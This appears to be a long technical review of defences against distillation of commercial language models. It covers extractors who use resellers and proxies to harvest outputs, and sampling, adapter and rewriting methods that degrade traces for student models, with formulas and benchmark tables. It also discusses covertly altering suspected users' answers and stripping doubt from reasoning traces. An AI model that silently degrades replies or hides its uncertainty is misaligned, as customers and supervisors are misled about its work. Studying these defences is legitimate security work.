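Resellers create the opposite difficulty, because many people share a few large accounts. The joint advisory says that extractors use cloud providers and aggregators, which pass requests to many companies' models, and that some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. It also describes "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access in places where the operator doesn't offer it. A busy reseller's account can have as much traffic as an enterprise's, with every kind of request mixed together. If 2% of that traffic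 is extraction, the MMD test will probably miss it, and banning the account would also cut off the other 98%.

The operator can ask legitimate resellers to attach a stable code to each of their customers' requests. It could then apply limits and detectors to each code without learning anybody's name. Operators that approve resellers could make these codes a condition of approval. According to Jiqizhixin, OpenAI's usage policies from 20 November require approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models. A dishonest reseller can give one customer a thousand codes, but the operator can check a sample, and a reseller caught doing this could lose a large business. A firm that rents a model for its own product should send such codes even if the operator doesn't ask, so that if one of its users is an extractor, the operator can block that user instead of the whole firm.

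Extractors also move between companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another route when one stops working, and campaigns that spread their traffic over several providers so that no provider sees all of it. OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum partly because other companies' models had the same weakness. Shared lists of fraudulent payment cards and network addresses would let each company recognise accounts that another has already banned. But if one company wrongly banned a customer, that customer could lose access to all of them within a day, so a match should lead to a closer look at the account, not an automatic ban.

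## Changing how tokens are sampled

An extractor who gets past an operator's account checks still has to train on the text the model returns. An operator who runs the inference software can try to make that text less useful for training by changing how the software samples each token.

This defence is difficult because text that helps a reader, such as the working that lets a customer check an answer, usually helps a student model too. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues tested this in *The Distillation Game* (2026), using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. It solved 0.76% of GSM8K's mathematics problems before distillation and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on the summarised reasoning that Gemini, Claude and GPT models return to customers, it solved between 52% and 55%.

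Changing how tokens are sampled may still hinder a student without much harm to readers, because the two use text differently. A person reads a reply for its meaning and can skip an odd word, while training changes a student's weights a little for every token, including those that don't affect the meaning. At many points the teacher also has several acceptable next tokens, such as "so", "thus" and "therefore". The choice hardly matters to the reader, but each token may push the student's weights in a different direction. An operator who could predict those directions could keep choosing the tokens that teach the student least.

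### What information theory guarantees

Random changes alone give little protection, because an extractor can average out noise that varies between replies. A fixed change is harder to remove. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the operator always uses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an extractor who collects more replies only gets a better estimate of the altered probabilities.

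*Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* (2025) analyzes how closely a student model can match a teacher from a limited number of randomly altered outputs. It derives a minimum for the student's error that depends on the size of the alterations and the number of queries. For certain kinds of alteration, the error stays above a constant for any extractor whose number of queries grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

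*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* shows that a student's loss grows at least with the square of how strongly the operator obscures the token scores. The three-token example behaves much the same way. If the operator moves 0.05 of the probability from the first token to the second, a perfect copy of the served distribution has a KL divergence of 0.006 from the original. Moving 0.10 raises this to 0.023, nearly four times as much. The paper also reports that real students had losses above the bound, but this doesn't show that the copies were poor, because any valid lower bound guarantees it.

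These guarantees offer less protection than they seem to, because they measure a copy's distance from the original teacher, and honest customers also receive altered outputs. A customer who gets the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets the same error as the perfect copy. The copy may also solve as many problems as the teacher, since several wordings can lead to the same answer. An alteration is worthwhile only if it harms models trained on the outputs much more than it harms customers who read them, and neither result shows how to find such an alteration.

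*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) uses information theory to learn a transformation of the scores that an API returns. The transformation preserves the teacher's accuracy while removing information that helps a student. The paper reports that it lowered one student's accuracy on GSM8K by 11.98%. But that student trained on the teacher's scores as well as on correct answers, so the result doesn't apply to an API that returns only text.

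### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) tries to find harmful tokens directly by adding a term to the ordinary sampling formula for how much each token would harm a student model. This is the retrofit whose overhead Dao and colleagues measured.

To estimate that harm, the operator needs a proxy student with weights θ and a loss ℓ(θ) that measures how badly the proxy does on the tasks worth protecting. Savani and colleagues use the proxy's prediction loss on a fixed dataset, such as a collection of worked problems. If q(i; θ) is the proxy's probability for token i, one small training step on that token changes the weights to θ + η∇log q(i; θ), where η is the size of the step and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The harm is the resulting change in the loss:

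Δ(i) = ℓ(θ + η∇log q(i; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

A positive value means that training on the token makes the proxy worse.

Computing this directly is impractical because, for every candidate token, the operator would have to make a trial update and then test the proxy on the whole dataset. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 500-token reply would require 16 million trial updates.

Savani and colleagues avoid this in two steps. When η is small, the harm per unit of step size is approximately a product of two gradients:

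Δ(i) / η ≈ ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log q(i; θ)

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ), is the same for every token. The operator computes it once, before serving any customers, and stores it as g. The other gradient still differs for every candidate. However, the same product is also the rate at which log q(i; θ) changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction g. The operator can estimate that rate by comparing two slightly different copies of the proxy:

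Δ̂(i) = [log q(i; θ + εg) − log q(i; θ − εg)] / 2ε

The harm score is a finite-difference estimate. The copy with weights θ + εg is slightly worse at the protected tasks than the original proxy, and the copy with θ − εg is slightly better. A token's score is positive if the worse copy is more likely to write it than the better copy. If ε is 0.01 and the worse and better copies give a token probabilities of 20.2% and 19.8%, its score is about 1. Running each copy once scores the whole vocabulary.

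The published pseudocode is slightly simpler and compares the worse copy with the unchanged proxy, which also takes two runs. In either version, rounding errors swamp the difference if ε is too small, and the approximation fails if ε is too large. Savani and colleagues used 0.01 and recommend choosing the value on the exact model the operator will use.

The model then samples its next token with weights of

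exp(log p(i) / T + λΔ̂(i))

where p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling. Unlike DOGe, the method lets an operator change the strength between requests without retraining anything.

Generating each token requires running the teacher once and the proxy twice. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter proxy, the proxy runs add about 86% to the computation, if computation is proportional to model size. Generation time can increase by much more. Allouah and colleagues found that generating the replies took 2.93 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 3.85 times as long on MATH.

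### A small change and a large one

The table applies the formula to the three-token example at a temperature of 1.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Harm score | With λ = 0.1 | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | +1 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.5, token A's weight is 0.6 × e^(−0.5) = 0.364 and token B's is 0.3 × e^(0.5) = 0.495. Token C keeps its weight of 0.1. The weights sum to 0.959, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The milder setting barely changes the probabilities, but the stronger one makes B the most likely token. A and B are equally likely at a λ of about 0.35. Switching from A to B makes no difference to the reader if the tokens are "so" and "thus", but it ruins the calculation if they are "plus" and "minus". The formula distinguishes these cases only through the teacher's probabilities.

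The harm score has no upper limit either. At λ = 0.5, a token with a teacher probability of 0.01% and a harm score of 10 has its weight multiplied by 148, which raises its probability to about 1.5%. If one such token were available at every position, a 500-token reply would contain about seven of them. Each stray token also becomes context for the next, so a single bad choice can lead to more. This probably explains much of the strange text the method produces.

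### How much students lose

The GSM8K results vary between the original paper's main experiments and two later tests, even though all of them used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The original paper plots most of its scores, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025), a talk by one of the paper's authors, gives some of them as numbers.

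| Test | Defended teacher | Student, ordinary traces | Student, defended traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter | 80% | 62% | about 45% |
| Allouah and colleagues | 82% | 57% | 34% |
| Dao and colleagues | 79% | 58% | 51% |

The results in the second and third rows are close when measured against what distillation normally adds. The student kept about 59% of its usual gain in one test and 52% in the other. The drops in score, 23 points in the second row and 7 in the third, are further apart because the students started from very different levels. Allouah and colleagues' student solved almost nothing before distillation, while Dao and colleagues' student already solved 43.5% of the problems. Different prompts, or a version of the student already tuned to follow instructions, could explain the difference in starting levels.

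Sampling this way also made the teachers less accurate. The teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% in Allouah and colleagues' test, and from 89% to 79% in Dao and colleagues' test. At a milder setting that left the teacher at 89%, the student trained on defended traces scored 60.5%, three points more than with ordinary sampling, so the defence gave no protection at that setting.

The harm scores prevent distillation with less damage to the teacher than plain noise does. Kolter reports that the student gained nothing from distillation once the defence had lowered the teacher's accuracy to 70%. Savani and colleagues had to lower it to 20% to get the same effect by raising the temperature.

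On MATH, a harder set of problems, Allouah and colleagues found a better trade-off. The teacher's score fell only from 61.8% to 61.2%, while the student's fell from 15.2% to 9.0%. Dao and colleagues saw no clear effect on the same benchmark, where the student scored 13 to 14% at every strength of the defence. They may have made the defence too weak, since their largest λ was about half the value in the other test. However, λ may not mean the same thing in both implementations.

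Results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU conflict too. Savani and colleagues report that a defence that lowered the teacher's accuracy by four points lowered the student's from 52% to as little as 40%. With the teacher at a similar accuracy of 68%, Dao and colleagues' student scored 49.4%, up from 25.6% before distillation. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a different defence, which steers the teacher's writing style, and found much weaker effects on multiple-choice questions than on open problems. It suggests that the listed options make the right answer easier to find.

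All these figures are for students that train on the traces as received. Allouah and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker recovers much of the lost accuracy.

### Right answers with unreadable reasoning

Savani and colleagues say their method preserves the model's utility, but they measure utility by the share of correct final answers. This measure doesn't capture the strange text that appears in their example reasoning traces. At a setting where the teacher got 82% of answers right, a trace about saving for a wallet reads normally until the end, where the girl in the problem becomes "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and includes a claim that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers, before the model solves the problem correctly. At 28%, long stretches of the trace are fragments in several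 languages.

Dao and colleagues use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning deteriorates in ways that make it harder to learn from. In one of their examples, the teacher works out the cost of jelly for a party, produces about 900 repetitions of Chinese characters, and still gives the correct answer of $15.

A reply like that can count as a success partly because of how these tests collect answers. Once the trace ends or reaches its length limit, the test software adds the words "Final Answer" and an opening bracket, then gives the model up to 32 more tokens to complete it. A teacher stuck in a loop may therefore still give the answer it worked out earlier. A customer doesn't get this help and might receive only the loop. Such loops may also be why replies in the earlier speed test seemed nearly twice as long with this defence,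 and customers who pay by the token would pay for every repetition.

Dao and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. To assess that, they had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 100 traces at each setting from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the mathematics was right. At about 79% teacher accuracy, traces from antidistillation sampling averaged 64.5, compared with 97.3 for ordinary sampling.

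That average may misrepresent a typical trace. The judge's instructions cap any trace with non-English characters at 24 points, so an average of 64.5 can come from a mixture of clean traces and complete failures. If the clean traces scored 97 and the failures 12, about 38% of the traces would be failures. Customers would notice those failures much more than slightly awkward writing in every trace.

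Fluency isn't a sufficient measure of quality either, because a fluent explanation can contain a wrong step. An operator testing one of these defences should measure, on its own traffic, how often the answer is right without help from the test software, how many replies contain visible junk, and how many contain a faulty step. Finding faulty steps requires someone who can follow the reasoning, but checking a few hundred replies would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

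### Blending the teacher with a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper sampling rule that should produce fewer stray tokens. They treat the defence as a game in which the operator may change the teacher's distribution only by a limited amount and wants the output to be worth as little as possible to a student. If v(i) is a token's value to the student, the operator's best choice is to sample with weights of

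p(i) · exp(−λv(i))

Antidistillation sampling is approximately this rule with the negative of the harm score as the value. Allouah and colleagues instead define the value as log p(i) − log q(i), which is large when the teacher finds a token much more likely than the proxy student does. The weights then simplify to

p(i)^(1−γ) · q(i)^γ

where γ takes the place of λ. They call this Product-of-Experts sampling. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the proxy's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a γ of 0.5 gives about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. A token does well only if both models find it plausible, so text that neither would write rarely gets through. The method needs one run of the proxy per token and no gradients.

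| Sampling | GSM8K teacher | GSM8K student | MATH teacher | MATH student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 57% | 61.8% | 15.2% | 1× |
| Antidistillation | 82.1% | 34% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 2.9× to 3.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 1.6× to 2.3× |

On GSM8K, the blend protects somewhat less than antidistillation sampling for a similar loss of teacher accuracy, but adds much less delay. Its traces are also easier to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated both methods' traces from 1 to 5 on whether each step was identifiable, relevant and checkable, and the blend got more high scores on both benchmarks. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source differed from Claude by 0.4 points on average.

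This rule protects the teacher by suppressing the tokens on which it is furthest ahead of a small model, but those are often what customers are paying for. In the tests γ was 0.65 and 0.75, so the proxy had more weight than the teacher. The teacher lost only two to six points, but it had 7 billion parameters and wasn't far ahead of the 3-billion-parameter proxy. A leading commercial model would be much further ahead of a small proxy, so a blend like this could reduce its performance much more.

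### Conflict-aware logit adapters

In October 2026, Dao and colleagues published a different approach to the garbled text, CALA (conflict-aware logit adapters), which is the trained adapter from their speed test. CALA is a structural defence, but it belongs beside the sampling methods because it learns in advance to make a similar change to the token probabilities.

The frozen teacher's last internal representation, h, normally produces a score z(i) for each token. The adapter is a small network that also takes h and computes a correction A(i), so the new score is

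z′(i) = z(i) + δA(i)

with δ between 0 and 1 to set the strength.

Like antidistillation sampling, the training favours what a worse student would write. For each batch of traces, the software moves a proxy student one small step that makes it worse at imitating the teacher. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, mostly at positions where the proxy is unsure. Afterwards the software discards the worsened proxy. Training uses only the proxy's 50 most likely tokens, and the operator doesn't need to run the proxy while serving customers.

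Two other parts of the training protect utility. One keeps the teacher's 50 most likely tokens close to their original probabilities. The other keeps the new distribution compatible with a prediction from one of the teacher's middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour fluent, less specialised wording.

The aims of protection and utility often pull the adapter in opposite directions, which is the conflict in the method's name. If g(u) is the gradient for utility and g(a) the gradient for anti-distillation, the training adds g(a) to g(u) with a weight of

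w = max(0, κ − g(u) · g(a) / ‖g(a)‖²)

The fraction measures how far the utility gradient already points in the anti-distillation direction. With κ at 0.5, as in the experiments, a fraction of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.3. If the gradients conflict, the fraction is negative. A fraction of −0.4 raises the weight to 0.9, so the utility training doesn't undo the protection.

Dao and colleagues trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics examples and ran each GSM8K test three times. The table gives the averages, with accuracies in percent. AS stands for antidistillation sampling.

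| Strength | AS teacher | AS student | AS fluency | CALA teacher | CALA student | CALA fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| Moderate | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| Strong | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| Strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

CALA produces more fluent text than antidistillation sampling at every strength, and its student scores are lower in the first three rows. In the last row, the student scores vary too much between runs to separate the methods. CALA is therefore an improvement, but it still doesn't give strong protection without making the teacher less accurate. With ordinary sampling, the student scored 57.5%, and CALA's mildest setting lowered that by only about a point, which is within the variation between runs. At the strong setting, the student kept 30% of its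 normal gain, but the teacher gave nearly twice as many wrong answers.

The benefits of CALA's individual parts are less certain. In a single run at the strongest setting, the student scored 34.2% against the full method. It scored 41.0% without the worsened proxy and 42.0% without the conflict-aware weight, at similar teacher accuracy. However, three runs of the full method averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

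CALA's traces also have faults. One ends abruptly with the word "absurd", and another starts with that word and then repeats the whole reasoning as the answer. At the strongest setting, one trace consists of about a thousand blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

Dao and colleagues also checked 100 traces by hand at the strong setting, one from each method for the same 50 problems, without knowing which method had produced which trace. They counted a trace as valid if every step was correct, the answer followed from the steps and the explanation was complete enough to verify. CALA had 36 valid traces out of 50 and antidistillation sampling had 31, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the traces with a correct answer, 6 of 42 from CALA and 9 of 40 from antidistillation sampling failed the check. They didn't check traces from the undefended teacher in this way, so it's unclear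 how many of these faults the defences caused.

The protection also depends on which student the extractor trains. Against a small Gemma model, CALA did better than antidistillation sampling at all four strengths. Against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, it did worse at the two strongest settings. At the strongest, the student scored 67.7% under CALA and 54.3% under antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling had used that same Qwen model as its proxy, so the defender had in effect guessed the extractor's choice. An operator can't count on guessing correctly, so averaging results over several plausible students is a better test than using the most favourable pairing.

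Style steering may be a faster alternative to antidistillation sampling and DOGe. *Antidistillation is Cheap* compares the three methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. It reports that style steering gives similar protection when a filter is applied before training, while taking much less development time and adding much less delay.

### Who can use these methods

Only an operator who controls decoding, the step that turns scores into tokens, can use antidistillation sampling or the blend. A firm that rents a model doesn't get the settings it would need. Logit bias, for example, stays the same throughout a reply, whereas harm scores change at every position. CALA requires more access still, because the adapter reads the teacher's internal representations. A company that serves a downloaded model from its own machines can use all three if it has a proxy that uses the same tokens.

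The operator must also apply the defence to the output that the extractor can see. If the API returns token probabilities, they have to be the altered ones, or the extractor can read the originals. If the operator hides the reasoning trace, altering it is pointless, as with DOGe, and may lead the model to a wrong answer. The defence would then have to work on the visible summary or answer, and the mathematics tests give little evidence of how well it would do there.

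Code and tool calls are harder still to protect. Savani and colleagues, Allouah and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues tested on mathematics, and some also used multiple-choice questions. But extractors in the 2026 campaigns also wanted coding and agentic work. A reader can ignore the word "piston" in an explanation, but in a program it may cause an error. The operator could switch the defence off inside code, but that would leave some of the most valuable text unprotected.

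Because λ can differ between requests, an operator could apply antidistillation sampling only to accounts that a detector has flagged. Most customers would keep getting ordinary replies, and the method would add little computation. A wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers and sometimes nonsense, possibly without knowing why. Anthropic has had to apologise for altering suspected distillers' answers without notice, so an operator should at least tell customers that it may alter their answers and give them a way to appeal.

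Kolter called the method "not a practical approach yet by any means" in April 2025, and the later tests support that assessment for a general service. The method's most basic problem is that the teacher has to keep reasoning from text the defence has just damaged. Rewriting a trace after the teacher has finished avoids this, because the answer no longer depends on the altered words.

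## Rewriting responses before they are returned

An operator can have a second program edit the model's answer once it is finished. If y is the model's reply to prompt x, the API returns R(x, y), where R is the rewriter, usually another language model given an instruction. This leaves decoding untouched, so a firm that rents its model can do it too.

Rewriting makes the customer wait longer. A model normally shows its reply as it writes, but a rewriter may need the whole draft before it can start. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token draft takes 20 seconds, and the customer sees nothing during that time and then has to wait for the rewrite. The rewriter can also make mistakes, such as dropping a condition, changing a number or breaking working code.

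### Searching for an instruction

Ma and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, as the rewriter. Their first instruction simply told the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the correct final answer. They then automated the search for a better one. A third language model saw the earlier instructions with their scores and proposed new ones. The score of an instruction p was

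f(p) = average over proxy students of [accuracy after original traces − accuracy after traces rewritten with p]

The search ran for five rounds, each with three new instructions and three variations on the best so far. To score each candidate, the researchers rewrote 100 mathematics traces, trained three proxy students on them and tested the students on 100 other problems. The whole search takes about 90 small training runs, and an operator would do it once.

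The winning instruction specifies an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that obscures the reasoning from non-specialists. It does not require the rewriter to keep the answer, so correctness depends on the rewriter following the argument. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a safer method, in which software copies the teacher's final answer onto the edited trace.

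In their method, a 3-billion-parameter model first reduces the trace to a skeleton, a list of short claims and the dependencies between them. A simple program then merges neighbouring steps, and the teacher writes the result out in dense prose without the intermediate working. The table compares both methods with earlier ones on GSM8K, using the same teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The two studies have different baselines, so each method should be compared with the undefended row from its own study.

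| Study | Defence | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | None | 88.8% | 57.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Trace rewriting | 91.6% | 8.6% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | None | 90.7% | 66.3% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Skeleton editing | 90.7% | 19.0% |

These results are much better than those of the sampling methods. On the harder MATH problems, both kinds of rewriting roughly halved the student's score, from about 15% to between 8% and 9%. Skeleton editing roughly doubled the processing time but was still at least 1.85 times as fast as antidistillation sampling on MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

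### Why the teacher's score can rise

The teacher in Ma and colleagues' test gained accuracy because a much larger model was correcting its mistakes. The gain disappears when the rewriter is no stronger than the teacher:

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
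| 120B | 120B | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an operator protecting its best model, since an operator with a much stronger rewriter would presumably sell the rewriter instead. Protection in those rows is weaker but still substantial.

The teacher's gains were larger on other benchmarks, about 22 points on MATH and up to 34.7 on MMLU-Pro. Some of this may come from the test's length limit. Hartman and colleagues used the same teacher and the same 2,048-token limit, and found that 51% of MATH traces were cut off before reaching an answer. The rewriter may therefore have been finishing some problems itself.

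### What the reader gets

Ma and colleagues also tried skipping the separate rewriting step and asking the teacher to reason in obscure language from the start. Students trained on those traces scored within three points of students trained on ordinary ones, so the rewriting step is essential.

In another of their tests, the Llama student scored 5.2% when it trained on final answers alone, compared with 8.6% on rewritten traces. Rewritten traces are therefore hardly more useful to an extractor than final answers alone, so the case for returning them depends on how much they help customers.

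Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The original traces averaged 4.01 and the rewritten ones 3.83, compared with 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. Readability alone fell from 3.96 to 3.73, a surprisingly small drop for text meant to confuse non-specialists. However, the judge was a language model, which handles technical vocabulary better than most customers do, so a test with human readers would be more convincing.

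Much of the protection comes from leaving out detail. When Li, Pan and colleagues returned only the main steps, without merging them or rewriting them as dense prose, the student model's GSM8K score fell from 66.3% to 44.3%, nearly half of the full method's effect. Rewriting the steps as dense prose lowered the score to 24.5%, and merging steps as well lowered it to 19.0%. An operator could return just a plain list of the main steps, which would protect less than the full method but serve readers better.

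### Removing thought anchors

Deleting a few sentences is a lighter kind of edit. TARS, a method from Hartman and colleagues, removes "thought anchors", the sentences in a reasoning trace that most influence what follows. These are often plans or remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Removing them is meant to poison the training data of a student model.

TARS finds the anchors using the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few concentrate on the same handful of sentences. TARS picks 32 such heads and scores each sentence by the attention it receives through them from sentences more than four places later. It then deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, followed by plans and self-checks, and removes the highest-scoring sentences first within each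 group. It never deletes the problem's set-up or the final answer. Scoring a trace takes one extra pass through the teacher and requires access to its attention values, so a firm that rents its model can't use this method.

There is some evidence that students pick up their teacher's anchors. In MATH traces, the overlap between a Llama student's five highest-scoring sentences and its teacher's rose from 0.33 before distillation to 0.41 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. This modest increase doesn't show that the anchors cause the student's improvement in mathematics. Deletion gives more direct evidence, because removing random sentences hurt the student much less than removing anchors did.

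Even so, the protection is inconsistent. TARS lowered most students' scores on mathematics, but it had no effect on MMLU-Pro and little effect on the smallest Llama student's MATH score. In a direct comparison on MATH, a Gemma student scored 11.9% after training on traces with ten sentences removed and 7.9% after training on traces from antidistillation sampling. However, antidistillation sampling made many of the teacher's answers wrong, while TARS left them unchanged.

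Hartman and colleagues want readers not to notice the edits. To estimate how noticeable the edits are, they measure how well another language model predicts the altered text (its perplexity), how many phrases it shares with the original, how close the two are in meaning, and how much the length changes. They also have Qwen3 8B rate coherence, fluency and completeness, and give an overall score from 1 to 5.

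| Traces | MATH rating | GSM8K rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 sentences removed | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 removed | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 15 removed | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| 30 removed | 2.56 | 1.06 |

GSM8K traces are shorter, so removing 15 sentences leaves little to read. On MATH, removing ten sentences raised perplexity by 46%, while antidistillation sampling at a similar rating raised it by 7%. However, the text produced by antidistillation sampling differed much more from the original in wording and meaning.

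None of these measures shows whether a person would notice that a trace had been altered. The judge rates only the quality of a trace, and no human readers took part. A better test would mix altered and original traces and count how often readers pick out the altered ones.

The paper also proves an upper limit on how different the edited text can be from the model's ordinary text, as measured by KL divergence:

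KL ≤ k · m · log(1/γ)

Here k is the number of separate gaps, m is the number of earlier tokens that affect the next one, and γ is the smallest probability the model gives any token. With k = 10, m = 100 and γ = 0.0001, the limit is about 9,200. That is far too high to rule out easy detection, so the formula is useful mainly for showing that the limit grows in proportion to the number of gaps.

Readers may notice the gaps most where the model corrected itself. Suppose a trace contains these sentences: "The four books cost £44. Wait, one of them is half price. The total is £40." Without the middle sentence, the total changes without explanation. TARS also removes expressions of doubt first, so the model seems more certain to the customer than it was. These sentences may be the most important ones in the trace for someone supervising an agent.

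### DistillGuard

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested simpler edits on a wider range of tasks. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied nine defences to the same stored answers and trained a separate copy of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each resulting set.

Three defences paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Of the remaining three, one removed the reasoning and two cut replies off, at 512 and 1,024 tokens. The benchmarks were MATH-500 for mathematics, HumanEval+ for Python programming and MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how much of its score the teacher lost, as an estimate of the harm to honest customers.

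| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher's loss, MATH-500 | Teacher's loss, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | n/a | n/a |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0 | 9.3% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0 | 9.9% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0 |
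| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0 |

Paraphrasing was a poor defence because it barely affected the student but made about a tenth of the teacher's programs fail. Jiang argues that a paraphrase which keeps an answer correct and complete also keeps what the student can learn from it. This fits with the success of trace rewriting, which removes or obscures steps that an ordinary paraphrase keeps. Paraphrasing may also have had little effect on the student because the paraphraser was the same model as the undistilled student, so it put the answers into words the student was already likely to produce.

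The wrong answers mainly made the student slightly worse at conversation. At the 30% setting, the teacher's mathematics score dropped from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's dropped by only 1.2 points. The wrong answers would therefore harm honest customers far more than the extractor.

Removing the reasoning was the only rewrite that had a large effect, cutting the student's mathematics score by more than half, to 31.4%. Programming was unaffected, probably because a program already contains the steps of its solution. The teacher's own mathematics score also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang sees this as a drawback of the defence, but deleting the working from a finished reply shouldn't change the answer, so the deletion step probably lost or damaged many of the answers too. If so, the student was trained on bad answers, and its score doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning.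 A carefully built service that hides the reasoning would also reduce accuracy for its customers much less than the teacher's drop suggests.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about two points. Jiang also gives no scores for the student before distillation. It was already a capable model, and if distillation improved it little, the defences had little to prevent. The teacher and student also come from the same family, which may make copying easier.

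### Everyone's responses or only suspects'

Rewriting every response requires no detector, and it covers extractors the operator hasn't found as well as people who buy transcripts second-hand. But it also gives every honest customer slower, less readable responses.

If a service alters only the responses it sends to suspected accounts, most honest customers are unaffected. The service in the earlier example has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. If its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, 1,000 honest customers get altered responses instead of a million. But 2,400 fraudulent accounts still get unaltered responses. At the average rate of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, those accounts would collect 1.6 million unaltered exchanges.

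*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) takes the selective approach with a system called Knowledge Trap. It tries to make extractors waste their queries on decoys, which are true but of little practical use, without changing the model's answers. The medical decoys, for example, include facts about the ancient theory that four bodily fluids govern health.

To build the decoys, the researchers had Gemini suggest about 4,200 medical topics and dropped those that overlapped with the benchmarks' terminology. They trained a small model on each remaining topic and kept the topic only if the training barely improved the model's benchmark performance. This left 1,500 topics, each with a question, an answer and links to three others. The API fees came to about $5 per subject area, not counting the training runs.

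When the system flags a user as a likely extractor, it adds a sentence to each reply suggesting that a decoy topic is related. An extractor whose software picks its next questions from the names in earlier replies will ask about the decoy. The stored answer to that question mentions three more decoys, which lead to others.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the student, and 500 queries. They measured agreement, which is how often the student's answers matched the teacher's.

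| Benchmark | No defence | Knowledge Trap |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| FinQA (finance) | 28.4% | 25.7% |
| ConvFinQA (finance) | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 41.5% | 35.3% |

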